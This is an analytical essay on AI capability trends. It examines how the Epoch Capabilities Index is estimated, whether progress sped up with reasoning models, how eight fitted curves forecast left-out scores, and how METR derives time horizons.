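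GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and according to Lee (2026) no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, with smaller gains each time than those of GPT-4 or the first reasoning models. These smaller gains can still add up to as much progress. Epoch AI calculates that the length of tasks models could complete half the time grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, both in line with the longer trend. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* suggests that progress has felt slower because releases are so frequent, with several companies adding points along the trend line.

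Greenblatt concludes that smooth benchmarks are a poor guide to a future when incentives might be very different. One commenter agrees that chasing records adds points to the curve, but replies that it doesn't prevent a jump, including one just before AI reaches human level. Researchers can release a gain in small pieces only if it comes in pieces and they choose to release it that way. Another commenter expects the same incentives to persist, with many people working hard for tiny improvements to a fairly mature technology. They disagree mostly about whether AI is already mature, which matters because the first key innovations in a technology tend to bring larger jumps than later refinements.

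One ability can also jump while the overall trend stays smooth. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. The gain came from changing the prompt, so there were no slightly better models to release in between.

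## The Epoch Capabilities Index drawn three ways

A single benchmark usually can't show a long trend, because most reach *saturation* within a few years and some within months. At saturation, models solve nearly all the tasks, so the scores no longer distinguish between strong models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a longer period by combining many benchmarks into one number for each model. The resulting series is long enough to draw as one line, two lines or joined points, and the three drawings give quite different impressions of 2024.

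### How Epoch AI estimates the index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),  where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A large α means the tasks are all about equally hard, so scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

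C, D and α can't be observed directly, so a computer looks for the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, using least squares with a small penalty on extreme values. The paper's data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models have scores on benchmarks from both sets or link the two through a chain of shared benchmarks.

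The scores determine only relative positions, because adding the same amount to every C and every D changes none of the predictions. Ho and colleagues set the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, and 38% and 63% on a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.1. The same gain in capability raises the predicted score by 10 percentage points on the nearly solved test and by about 25 on the harder one.

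Epoch AI scales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum score. When the index launched, a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete half the time.

The fit doesn't use release dates, so a straight line or a bend in the index over time doesn't come from an assumption about how fast AI progresses. Either could still come from the choice of benchmarks, or from describing each model by a single number. Claude models, for instance, do better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images as well as text.

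### Thirteen records and one line

Thirteen models from GPT-4 onwards beat every earlier score in Epoch AI's published table, which has data up to December 2025. The table below gives their scores and how far each lies above or below two fitted trends: a single least-squares line, and a pair of lines that Epoch AI fitted to a slightly longer series. The last column gives the slope of the segment from the previous record to each model in a joined-point plot.

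| Model | Release date | ECI | Distance from one line | Distance from two lines | Segment slope, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 125.80 | +7.6 | +5.3 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.57 | −3.9 | −1.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.25 | −4.6 | −2.2 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.33 | −4.7 | −2.5 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 132.32 | −1.1 | +1.0 | 132 |
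| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.43 | −0.9 | +0.4 | 14 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.28 | +1.7 | +2.2 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 Apr 2025 | 144.03 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 6 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 146.76 | +2.0 | +1.6 | 142 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 148.75 | +2.0 | +1.2 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | +1.3 | 0.0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.33 | −0.5 | −2.2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.99 | +1.7 | −0.3 | 32 |

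The single line rises 12.7 points a year, accounts for 90% of the variance in the scores, and looks like steady progress on a chart. The scores deviate from it in roughly the pattern of an accelerating series. GPT-4 is far above the line, the next five models are below it, and most of the later ones are above it. The run-chart tests don't flag this pattern because the longest run on one side is only five scores and the series crosses the line six times.

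GPT-4 strongly affects the slope of this line because it came almost a year before the next record. Without it, the slope would be 16.0 points a year instead of 12.7. Its score is also one of the least certain in the series, with a confidence interval from 114.60 to 132.66. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released three months later scored only 121.85.

### Joined points and false cliffs

Joining the points produces a much more dramatic chart. The line is nearly flat for a year, rising from 125.80 to 126.57. It then climbs through 2024, gaining 5.85 points in the 96 days between o1-mini and o1, OpenAI's early reasoning models. Two segments are especially steep. The index rises 3.99 points in the 11 days from GPT-4o to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a rate of 132 points a year, and 2.73 points in the week from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3, a rate of 142 points a year.

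Neither cliff is good evidence of a sudden advance, because the models on either side of each have overlapping confidence intervals. GPT-4o's interval runs from 117.87 to 130.63 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 125.18 to 134.01, an overlap of more than 5 points. The intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlap too. By contrast, o1-mini's interval ends at 138.01, below the start of o1's at 139.85, although the segment leading to o1 on the chart is only about a sixth as steep as either cliff.

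A data error probably caused the first cliff. The December table had a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024. The table that Epoch AI used in September 2026 has two entries, one for the May 2024 version with 127.17 points and one for the September 2024 version with 132.69. The old entry seems to have combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date. After the correction, neither version holds a record, because GPT-4o was already ahead of the first and o1-mini came out 12 days before the second.

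The other cliff also became less steep, mostly because Gemini 2.5 Pro's listed release date moved nine days earlier, from 9 April to 31 March 2025. The rise from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3 is now 2.43 points in 16 days, or about 55 points a year.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet fills the gap in the record series, so there are again 13 records up to Gemini 3 Pro. The corrections removed the steepest parts of the joined-point plot but barely changed the slope of a single line fitted to the records, which went from 12.7 to 12.6 points a year.

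A model's score can change even if it has no new test results, because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together and repeats the fit when new data arrive. Between the two tables, o3-pro fell from 148.75 to 147.51, and its lead over o3 shrank from 1.99 points to 0.45. GPT-5.2 rose from 152.03 to 153.31 while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 153.99 to 153.06, so GPT-5.2 moved ahead. A chart that combined Gemini 3 Pro's old score with GPT-5.2's new one would still show Gemini 3 Pro ahead. Scores have continued to change. GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.06 points in the September table, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 162. All the points on a chart should therefore come from the same version of the index.

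### Two lines

In its analysis of the December data, Epoch AI replaced the single line with two that meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint, fitted the best pair of lines for each, and kept the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals, 8 April 2024. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the fits with AIC and BIC, two standard scores that are lower for a closer fit and higher for each added parameter. Going from one line to two lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. By AIC the evidence favours two lines about 13 to 1, and by BIC about 6 to 1. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the records, and two lines scored better in 90% of them on AIC and about 80% on BIC. This is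 decent evidence of a change, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date is March 2023 to August 2024.

The early slope depends heavily on models from before GPT-4. Epoch AI fitted two lines to 17 records, four of which date from December 2021 to March 2022. The first record was DeepMind's Gopher, with 104.03 points. The index rose 21.8 points in the 15 months from Gopher to GPT-4, or about 17 points a year, which is faster than the rate after the breakpoint. It then barely changed for a year. The first line averages the climb and the pause, giving a slope of 8.3 points a year. The two-line chart therefore shows slow progress followed by fast progress, while joining the same 17 points shows progress that was fast, then slow, then fast again.

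Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, and Gopher's confidence interval is 27 points wide. Without the early models, lines fitted to the 13 records in the table, with the breakpoint still at 8 April 2024, have slopes of 2.7 and 16.2 points a year, a sixfold speed-up. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions don't change substantially without the older data. Progress speeds up with or without the early models, but the "almost twice as fast" figure depends on four uncertain scores for the earlier rate.

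The model also can fit a bend but not a jump, because the two lines must meet. (In the formula for level and slope changes given earlier, β₂ is fixed at zero.) If reasoning models brought a jump in September 2024, the fitted line would have to steepen too early to reach the higher level. Along with the misdated Gemini score, this may help explain why the estimated breakpoint comes five months before the first reasoning model. The fit partly matches this pattern, since it is about 2 points too high for the three records around the breakpoint and 2 points too low for o1. Epoch AI later compared eight curves, including one that allows both a jump and a bend.

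The choice between one line and two soon affects forecasts. Extended to November 2026, a year after Gemini 3 Pro, the single line reaches 165.0 and the second of the two lines reaches 169.8.

### How large was the step to o1?

AI Impacts' measure, which expresses a jump in years of earlier progress, gives a modest answer. At the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year, the step from o1-mini to o1 is

(142.28 − 136.43) / 8.3 − 96/365 ≈ 0.44 years

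OpenAI's o1 came a little less than half a year early. To reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump, it would have needed a gain of about 85 points, more than the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Cerebras-GPT-13B, a weak model from 2023 that scored 72.92.

Starting from o1-mini is arguably unfair, since it was a reasoning model too. Starting from GPT-4o includes both steps and avoids the doubtful Gemini score. The index rose 13.95 points from GPT-4o to o1 in 218 days, which puts o1 about 1.1 years ahead of the old trend. But a lasting increase in the rate of progress would also build up a lead over seven months, so this larger lead is less clearly the result of a jump.

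### How soon would an acceleration show?

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which model capabilities rose at a steady rate that suddenly increased, while new benchmarks became harder at a constant rate. They generated noisy benchmark scores from these capabilities and difficulties, estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, and fitted two lines to the estimates for the leading models. They counted the acceleration as detected if the second line's slope exceeded the first's by a large enough factor.

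With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months when all models sped up. It detected a fourfold increase only slightly sooner. Noise had a much larger effect, and raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If a real acceleration occurred in one of every five periods and the method never missed one, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it with other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

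In the real data, the same procedure put the break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. These rates are about 8 and 16 ECI points a year when converted using the two models that anchor the index, which is close to Epoch AI's own estimate. The second rate is 1.95 times the first, just short of the threshold of 2, so the change would not have counted as a detected break. The agreement with Epoch AI's estimate isn't independent confirmation, because both estimates use Epoch AI's benchmark data and nearly the same fitting procedure.

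The simulated accelerations were all bends, so these tests don't show how often the method would mistake a one-off jump for a lasting acceleration.

### One industry bend or two company bends?

The record series mixes companies, so its slope can change when a different company takes the lead. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 bend came from an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the field for long enough that its own trend nearly matched the industry's. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company accelerated, so this speedup let it catch up.

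This affects how we explain the second bend. Many people attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help write code and run experiments. Nobody had proposed that explanation for OpenAI in 2024, when agents weren't good enough. As nostalgebraist points out, each company doubled its speed once, rather than the frontier doubling twice and ending up four times as fast. Anthropic's doubling could be the effect of large-scale training for reasoning, arriving a year or so later than it did at OpenAI.

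Epoch AI's September 2026 table supports much of this. OpenAI's record score rose only about 2 points a year from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. o1-mini set the next record 37 days later, scoring 7.6 points higher. From o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the record rose about 16 points a year. The scores therefore show a jump followed by a steeper line. The slope far more than doubled, mainly because the series begins with GPT-4's unusually high score.

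Progress in the record score among other companies' models also sped up. Starting from Anthropic's Claude 2 in July 2023, that record rose about 10 points a year until September 2024 and 16 points a year over the following twelve months, partly because of models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The earlier figure is based on five models. Starting a few months sooner, with two weaker models from Meta and Google, raises it to 13.5 and leaves only a slight acceleration. The rest of the industry probably sped up less than OpenAI did, but how much less depends on the starting point.

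The same table shows Anthropic's late bend, though the slope less than doubles. Anthropic's records follow a line of 12.5 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the fitted slope is 18.9 points a year, about one and a half times the earlier rate. Without Fable 5 it would be 16.2, or 1.3 times the earlier rate, so that model alone accounts for nearly half of the apparent increase.

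The joined points complicate nostalgebraist's explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model on the list, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points more than the company's previous best, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. Over the next seven months Anthropic gained only 5.1 points. Reasoning therefore seems to have first given Anthropic a jump in score without a lasting increase in its rate of improvement. If reasoning also explains the acceleration in late 2025, something about the training, such as its scale, must have changed again.

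The opposing view draws on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal information. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain, though METR cites no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the conclusion convincing and summarises the estimate as a doubling of the pace since October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check the argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

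METR's 1.9-fold figure also comes from a different index, the AECI, which is Anthropic's own version, calculated from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The slopes of 1.5 times in the public index and 1.9 times in the AECI therefore don't contradict each other.

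In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart without the trend lines, with only the public models, and with only the largest models of each period, out of concern that the lines framed the data too strongly. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump at Mythos, a line of Anthropic models larger than its Opus models, fits quite well if the slope also increases afterwards, to 1.63 times its earlier value. That fit leaves out the smaller Sonnet models, so the jump may not account for the whole difference between 1.63 and 1.9.

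If AI's help with research had already started to compound, one would eventually expect a second bend in the industry's record series. There was none by June 2026. When Fable 5 took the lead, it was only half a point above the straight line that Epoch AI had fitted to record-setting reasoning models since September 2024. This fits nostalgebraist's account, in which Anthropic caught up with a line that OpenAI was already on. It can't rule out the other account, because Fable 5 was the only Anthropic model in the series, and a company that accelerates from behind doesn't affect the record until it takes the lead.

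## Eight curves tested on the arrival of reasoning models

The two lines that put a break in the ECI in April 2024 had to meet at the breakpoint, so they could show a change in slope but not a jump. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI dropped that restriction and compared eight curves on four measures of capability, ranking the curves by how well they predicted scores left out of the fit. On three of the four measures, the curve that predicted best was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, with a jump between them.

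### Four measures of capability

Two of the measures already existed. One is the ECI, which Epoch AI extended back to March 2022 by adding a score for GPT-3.5. The other is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model is expected to complete half the time. Epoch AI used the natural logarithm of the time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line.

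Epoch AI built the other two measures itself. The Combined Math Index uses results on individual questions from several sets of mathematics problems, some at the level of school competitions and some much harder. It uses the same S-shaped formula and scale as the ECI, but assigns a difficulty and slope to each question rather than to each benchmark.

The fourth measure comes from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual data sets. On some of its tasks a model can score points by guessing, and on others even an excellent solution stays well below 100%. Epoch AI therefore converted each raw accuracy into a share of the achievable range:

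adjusted score = max(0, (raw − guessing) / (maximum − guessing))

If guessing gives 20% and the practical maximum is 90%, a raw accuracy of 55% becomes 0.5.

### The curves

The table lists the eight curves, roughly from slowest to fastest implied growth. Here y is the measure and t is the time in years since the first observation. The other quantities are parameters fitted by least squares.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
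|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | y = a₁ + b₁t for non-reasoning models, y = a₂ + b₂t for reasoning models | A separate level and rate for each type |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t), c ≥ 0 | A very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
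| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, p > 1 | An acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct), c > 0 | A rate that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at date t₀ |

The piecewise curve includes a breakpoint only if the improvement in fit outweighs the BIC penalty for the extra parameters. Of the eight curves, only the reasoning split can jump. METR's measure is already a logarithm, so an exponential curve on it means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

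### Four ways to prepare the data

Epoch AI fitted the curves to four versions of each data set. The first three, described earlier, are the record series, the daily series that carries the best score forward, and the daily series that interpolates between records. The fourth, "named releases", contains the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, but not minor variants.

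Interpolating matters because companies now release models far more often than they did in 2023. Suppose capability rises steadily by 12 points a year while releases go from yearly to monthly. On an average day, the best available model is half an interval old. With yearly releases it is six months, or 6 points, behind what the laboratories can do, and with monthly releases it is half a point behind. The change therefore adds 5.5 points to the carried-forward series, and a curve fitted to that series will show an acceleration that never happened. The interpolated series stays on the true trend under both schedules, because the releases lie on the trend and so do the straight lines between them.

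Frequent releases also distort a record series. Epoch AI's September 2026 table has 5 ECI records in the 18 months before the first reasoning models and 13 in the 21 months after. If every record counts once, the later period has most of the influence on both the fit and the average error. For the two series of individual models, Epoch AI therefore calculated the errors both per release and on interpolated days.

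Interpolation has its own drawbacks. It spreads each jump evenly over the time between releases, so the 6.6-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini becomes a steady 12-week climb. This should slightly favor the smooth curves. Interpolation also relies on hindsight, because the value for a day between two releases depends on the later release's score. And it can't remove records set by luck, which become more common as more models come out. Still, Epoch AI reports that its main conclusions held in all four versions.

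### Forecasting scores left out of the fit

To avoid favouring curves just for having more parameters, Epoch AI used an *expanding window*. It fitted each curve to the earliest part of a series, forecast the later scores, measured the errors, then added one observation to the training data and repeated. The first window ended in January 2024 for METR's time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics, and January 2025 for WeirdML.

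The measure of error is the root mean square error, for n later scores yᵢ and forecasts ŷᵢ:

error = √[Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / n]

Epoch AI calculated it for the next score alone and for all scores within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months after the window ended. It chose six months as the main test before seeing the results, because a shorter period would hardly count as forecasting and a longer one would leave too few windows.

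As an example, the table below applies the test to the record scores in the September table. It shows the six-month errors, in ECI points, for three windows and three of the curves. For the split, only the line for reasoning models matters, because all the later records belong to reasoning models.

| Last model in the window | Later records within six months | Single line | Quadratic | Reasoning line |
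|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 2 | 10.5 | 3.2 | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 4 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 4 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

No curve is best in every window. In June 2024 the single line rose only 2.3 points a year and missed o1 by almost 13 points. The quadratic did much better because the last few scores before the cutoff were already rising faster. Fourteen months later the quadratic did by far the worst. The two have almost the same average error over the three windows, 5.0 and 4.8 points, although they missed in opposite directions.

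This test is easier than real forecasting in one respect. Epoch AI refits the index as results arrive, so a forecaster in June 2024 would have had slightly different scores.

Since an average over few windows can depend on a single model, Epoch AI also checked how stable its rankings were. It found the curve with the lowest average six-month error, then left out each observation in turn and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the "best-performing" set. For the daily series, it left out blocks of 10% of the data, because removing one day from a line drawn between two records changes almost nothing. The 5% rule is generous for short series, since with fewer than 20 models, beating the original winner once is enough to join the set. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate and doesn't treat it as a formal test.

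### A jump and a steeper line

The reasoning split performed best across the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. According to Epoch AI, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as steep. But several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the study couldn't establish a precise growth rate.

A smooth curve hides a jump by spreading it over the months on both sides. The quadratic fitted up to GPT-5 is 1.4 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the last record before the jump, and 3.9 points below o1. It has to bend upwards to get from one level to the other, and it keeps bending after the jump. By August 2025 it is 2.4 points above GPT-5 and rising 25 points a year, while the line through the reasoning models is rising 14 points a year. A reader who saw only the quadratic would conclude that progress had been speeding up all along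 and would continue to.

Accelerating curves can still do nearly as well in the test. They have an advantage in the early windows, when a straight line fitted to non-reasoning models is far too low. They also improve as scores accumulate after the jump, and the quadratic's error fell by half between the second window and the third. Finally, six months is too short for the remaining differences to become large. The quadratic and the reasoning line fitted in December 2025 are 7 points apart after six months, but they would be 33 points apart after two years.

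In its September 2026 follow-up, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to non-reasoning and reasoning models, so the jump can be measured separately from the change of slope. The line for the leading non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises 6.4 points a year, and the line for the leading reasoning models rises 14.2. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, the lines stand at about 132.6 and 137.3. The jump is therefore about 4.7 points, or nearly nine months of progress at the old rate.

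The jump is a much more robust result than the change of slope. GPT-4 strongly affects the slope, as it did for the single line through all the records. Refitting without GPT-4 raises the non-reasoning slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year and reduces the speed-up from 2.2 times to 1.3, while the jump hardly changes, from 4.7 to 4.9 points. GPT-4 was a real record and there is no good reason to exclude it, but the confidence interval for its score is more than 9 points wide. If it had the score of the version that OpenAI released three months later, the slope would be 8.3 points a year and the speed-up 1.7 times. The leave-one-out check doesn't address this sensitivity, because it tests which curve performs best, not how steep that curve's lines are.

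The best evidence for the jump comes from models that have both a reasoning and an ordinary version. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model on the same day. The Thinking version has an ECI of 144.8 and the ordinary Instruct version 139.0. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, came out less than a month after it and scored 6.6 points higher. The confidence intervals don't overlap in either pair. These differences are close to the gap between the lines, and they can't come from GPT-4's score or from a general speed-up over time. The gain varies, however. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored only 1 point more than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash released the month before.

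### Model type or release date

Giving reasoning models their own line relies on hindsight, because by April 2026 their importance was already well known. Expanding windows guard against curves that fit noise, since such curves usually forecast badly, but not against a category that the analyst picked after seeing how things turned out.

The second line needs at least two reasoning models, so nobody could have drawn it in June 2024. On the ECI it became possible only in December 2024, when o1 followed o1-mini, and by then the jump had already happened. Ho and colleagues chose the introduction of reasoning models as the starting point for a forecast because they considered it "maximally pessimistic". A split by model type describes the past well and is useful for forecasts made afterwards, but it couldn't have given advance warning of the jump.

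The same difficulty arose again in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174. Globaia's *The Acceleration* leaves open whether the rise is a one-off or the start of a steeper climb. If it is another jump, a separate line for the new models will probably fit very well a year from now.

The record series also can't separate the effect of model type from that of date. Every record up to June 2024 belongs to a non-reasoning model and every later one to a reasoning model, so anything else that changed in the summer of 2024 would explain the two lines equally well. Models that weren't overall records are more informative. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model from February 2025, was still near the earlier line after reasoning models had risen above it. It scored 137.6, about 5 points below o1, a reasoning model two months older.

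That comparison has no non-reasoning models after GPT-4.5 because Epoch AI, for simplicity, counts every later model as a reasoning model, including some that arguably aren't. One is Moonshot's Kimi K2 from July 2025, which scored 140.6 and later got a separate Thinking version. Adding it to the non-reasoning line raises the slope only from 6.4 to 7.0, so the simplification makes little difference.

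Even a perfect sorting of the models wouldn't identify the cause, because, as Epoch AI points out, several changes came within a few months of one another. Companies began to use far more computing power while a model was answering. They relied more on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Models also began to write out long chains of reasoning before they answered. The split combines all three changes, as do the Qwen and DeepSeek pairs.

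Some of the speed-up seems to have come before models used long chains of reasoning. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on LessWrong, fitted two joined lines to METR's record scores and dated the change to about February or March 2024, half a year before o1-preview. When the post repeated the fit with random points left out, 95% of the estimated breakpoints fell before mid-May. Several models without long reasoning were already on the faster line. One commenter suggests reinforcement learning could explain this, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so good at programming in June 2024 that people suspected Anthropic had used it.

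As with the ECI's April 2024 breakpoint, this date may be too early because the fit forced the two lines to meet. The post later fitted separate lines to the two types of model and took the result as good evidence that long reasoning was responsible. But the best non-reasoning models also gained 11 ECI points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, after almost no gain the year before, which suggests that something changed early in 2024. Most likely, models of every kind had begun improving faster by the spring of 2024, and reasoning then added a jump of about 5 points. It is much less certain how much steeper reasoning made the line afterwards.

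### Mathematics, programming and WeirdML

The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI notes that companies have deliberately worked on both, and that a computer can check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

The three measures are also not independent. The ECI already includes mathematics benchmarks, so some of the same results count towards two of them. Benchmark makers may also have introduced a shared bias. A new benchmark has to be hard for current models, and many of the hard ones now require long chains of steps. If the tests increasingly depend on reasoning, models trained to reason will do better than others on all of them, and agreement between the measures is weaker confirmation than it seems.

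More recent results also differ by subject. Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an overall ECI of 166, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a mathematics score of 170 means the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with an overall score of 170. Results outside benchmarks are less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. This is weak evidence about the rate of improvement, since a model can improve quickly and still fall short.

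Of the four measures, only WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration. A single straight line over the whole period gave the best forecasts. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI says recent reinforcement learning may have helped less on this benchmark because it hasn't concentrated on working under such limits.

A simpler possibility is that WeirdML has too few early scores to reveal a break. Its data cover only about a year before reasoning models, which leaves the slope of a line fitted to that period very uncertain. The first training window also ended in January 2025, four months after the release of o1-mini and o1-preview. The WeirdML test therefore required no forecasts across the arrival of reasoning models, which is where a single line made its worst errors in the ECI test. The WeirdML result is a reason to doubt that the acceleration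 was universal, but it isn't strong evidence that the rate of progress on WeirdML stayed the same.

### What the split implies for forecasts

Two straight lines suggest a simple forecast, which is to extend the second one. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, separate reasoning from the rest of a model's ability in a similar way and reach a different conclusion. In their model the two parts multiply:

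time horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

The reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. Multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale, so the arrival of reasoning raises the curve by log(1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability). The curve jumps if the first reasoning models already reason well, and it is steeper for as long as their reasoning keeps improving.

So far this agrees with the reasoning split. But Ge and colleagues argue that each part follows an S-shaped curve, growing fast soon after a technology appears and levelling off later. They think that growth in base ability slowed as larger training runs became too expensive, and that reasoning then kept the total rising. On this view the steep second line is the middle of an S-curve and will flatten unless there is another breakthrough. They consider both this account and continued exponential growth plausible.

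None of Epoch AI's eight curves is S-shaped, so the study can't distinguish a lasting change of rate from a temporary one. In its test, separate lines gave good forecasts over six months, but the middle of an S-curve is almost straight over so short a period.

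## METR's time-horizon chart and its competing curves

METR's time horizon was one of the three measures on which a jump and a steeper line gave the best forecasts. METR also publishes a separate chart of time horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* has compared it to Moore's law. Each point on the chart is estimated by one statistical fit rather than measured directly, and the trend line comes from a second fit through the points. Analysts who accept the points still disagree about whether the line through them should be straight, bent or curved.

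### From tasks to a time horizon

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the next step is to fit a logistic curve for each model. It predicts the chance of success, p, from the length of the task in human minutes, t. In Nguyen and Fithian's notation the curve is

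ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A model with a higher α does better at every task length, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the t for which log₂ t = α/β.

A hypothetical model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has α/β = 7, so its 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The curve gives it a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and 24% on an eight-hour task. For an 80% chance, the left side of the equation must equal ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is only 26 minutes.

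A model with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than an even chance on a particular two-hour task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This first fit does not use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the exponential growth on the chart is therefore an observation, not an assumption of the method.

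### From slope to doubling time

The second fit is a least-squares line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release date. If the line rises b doublings a year, then

doubling time = 365/b days, and growth per year = 2ᵇ

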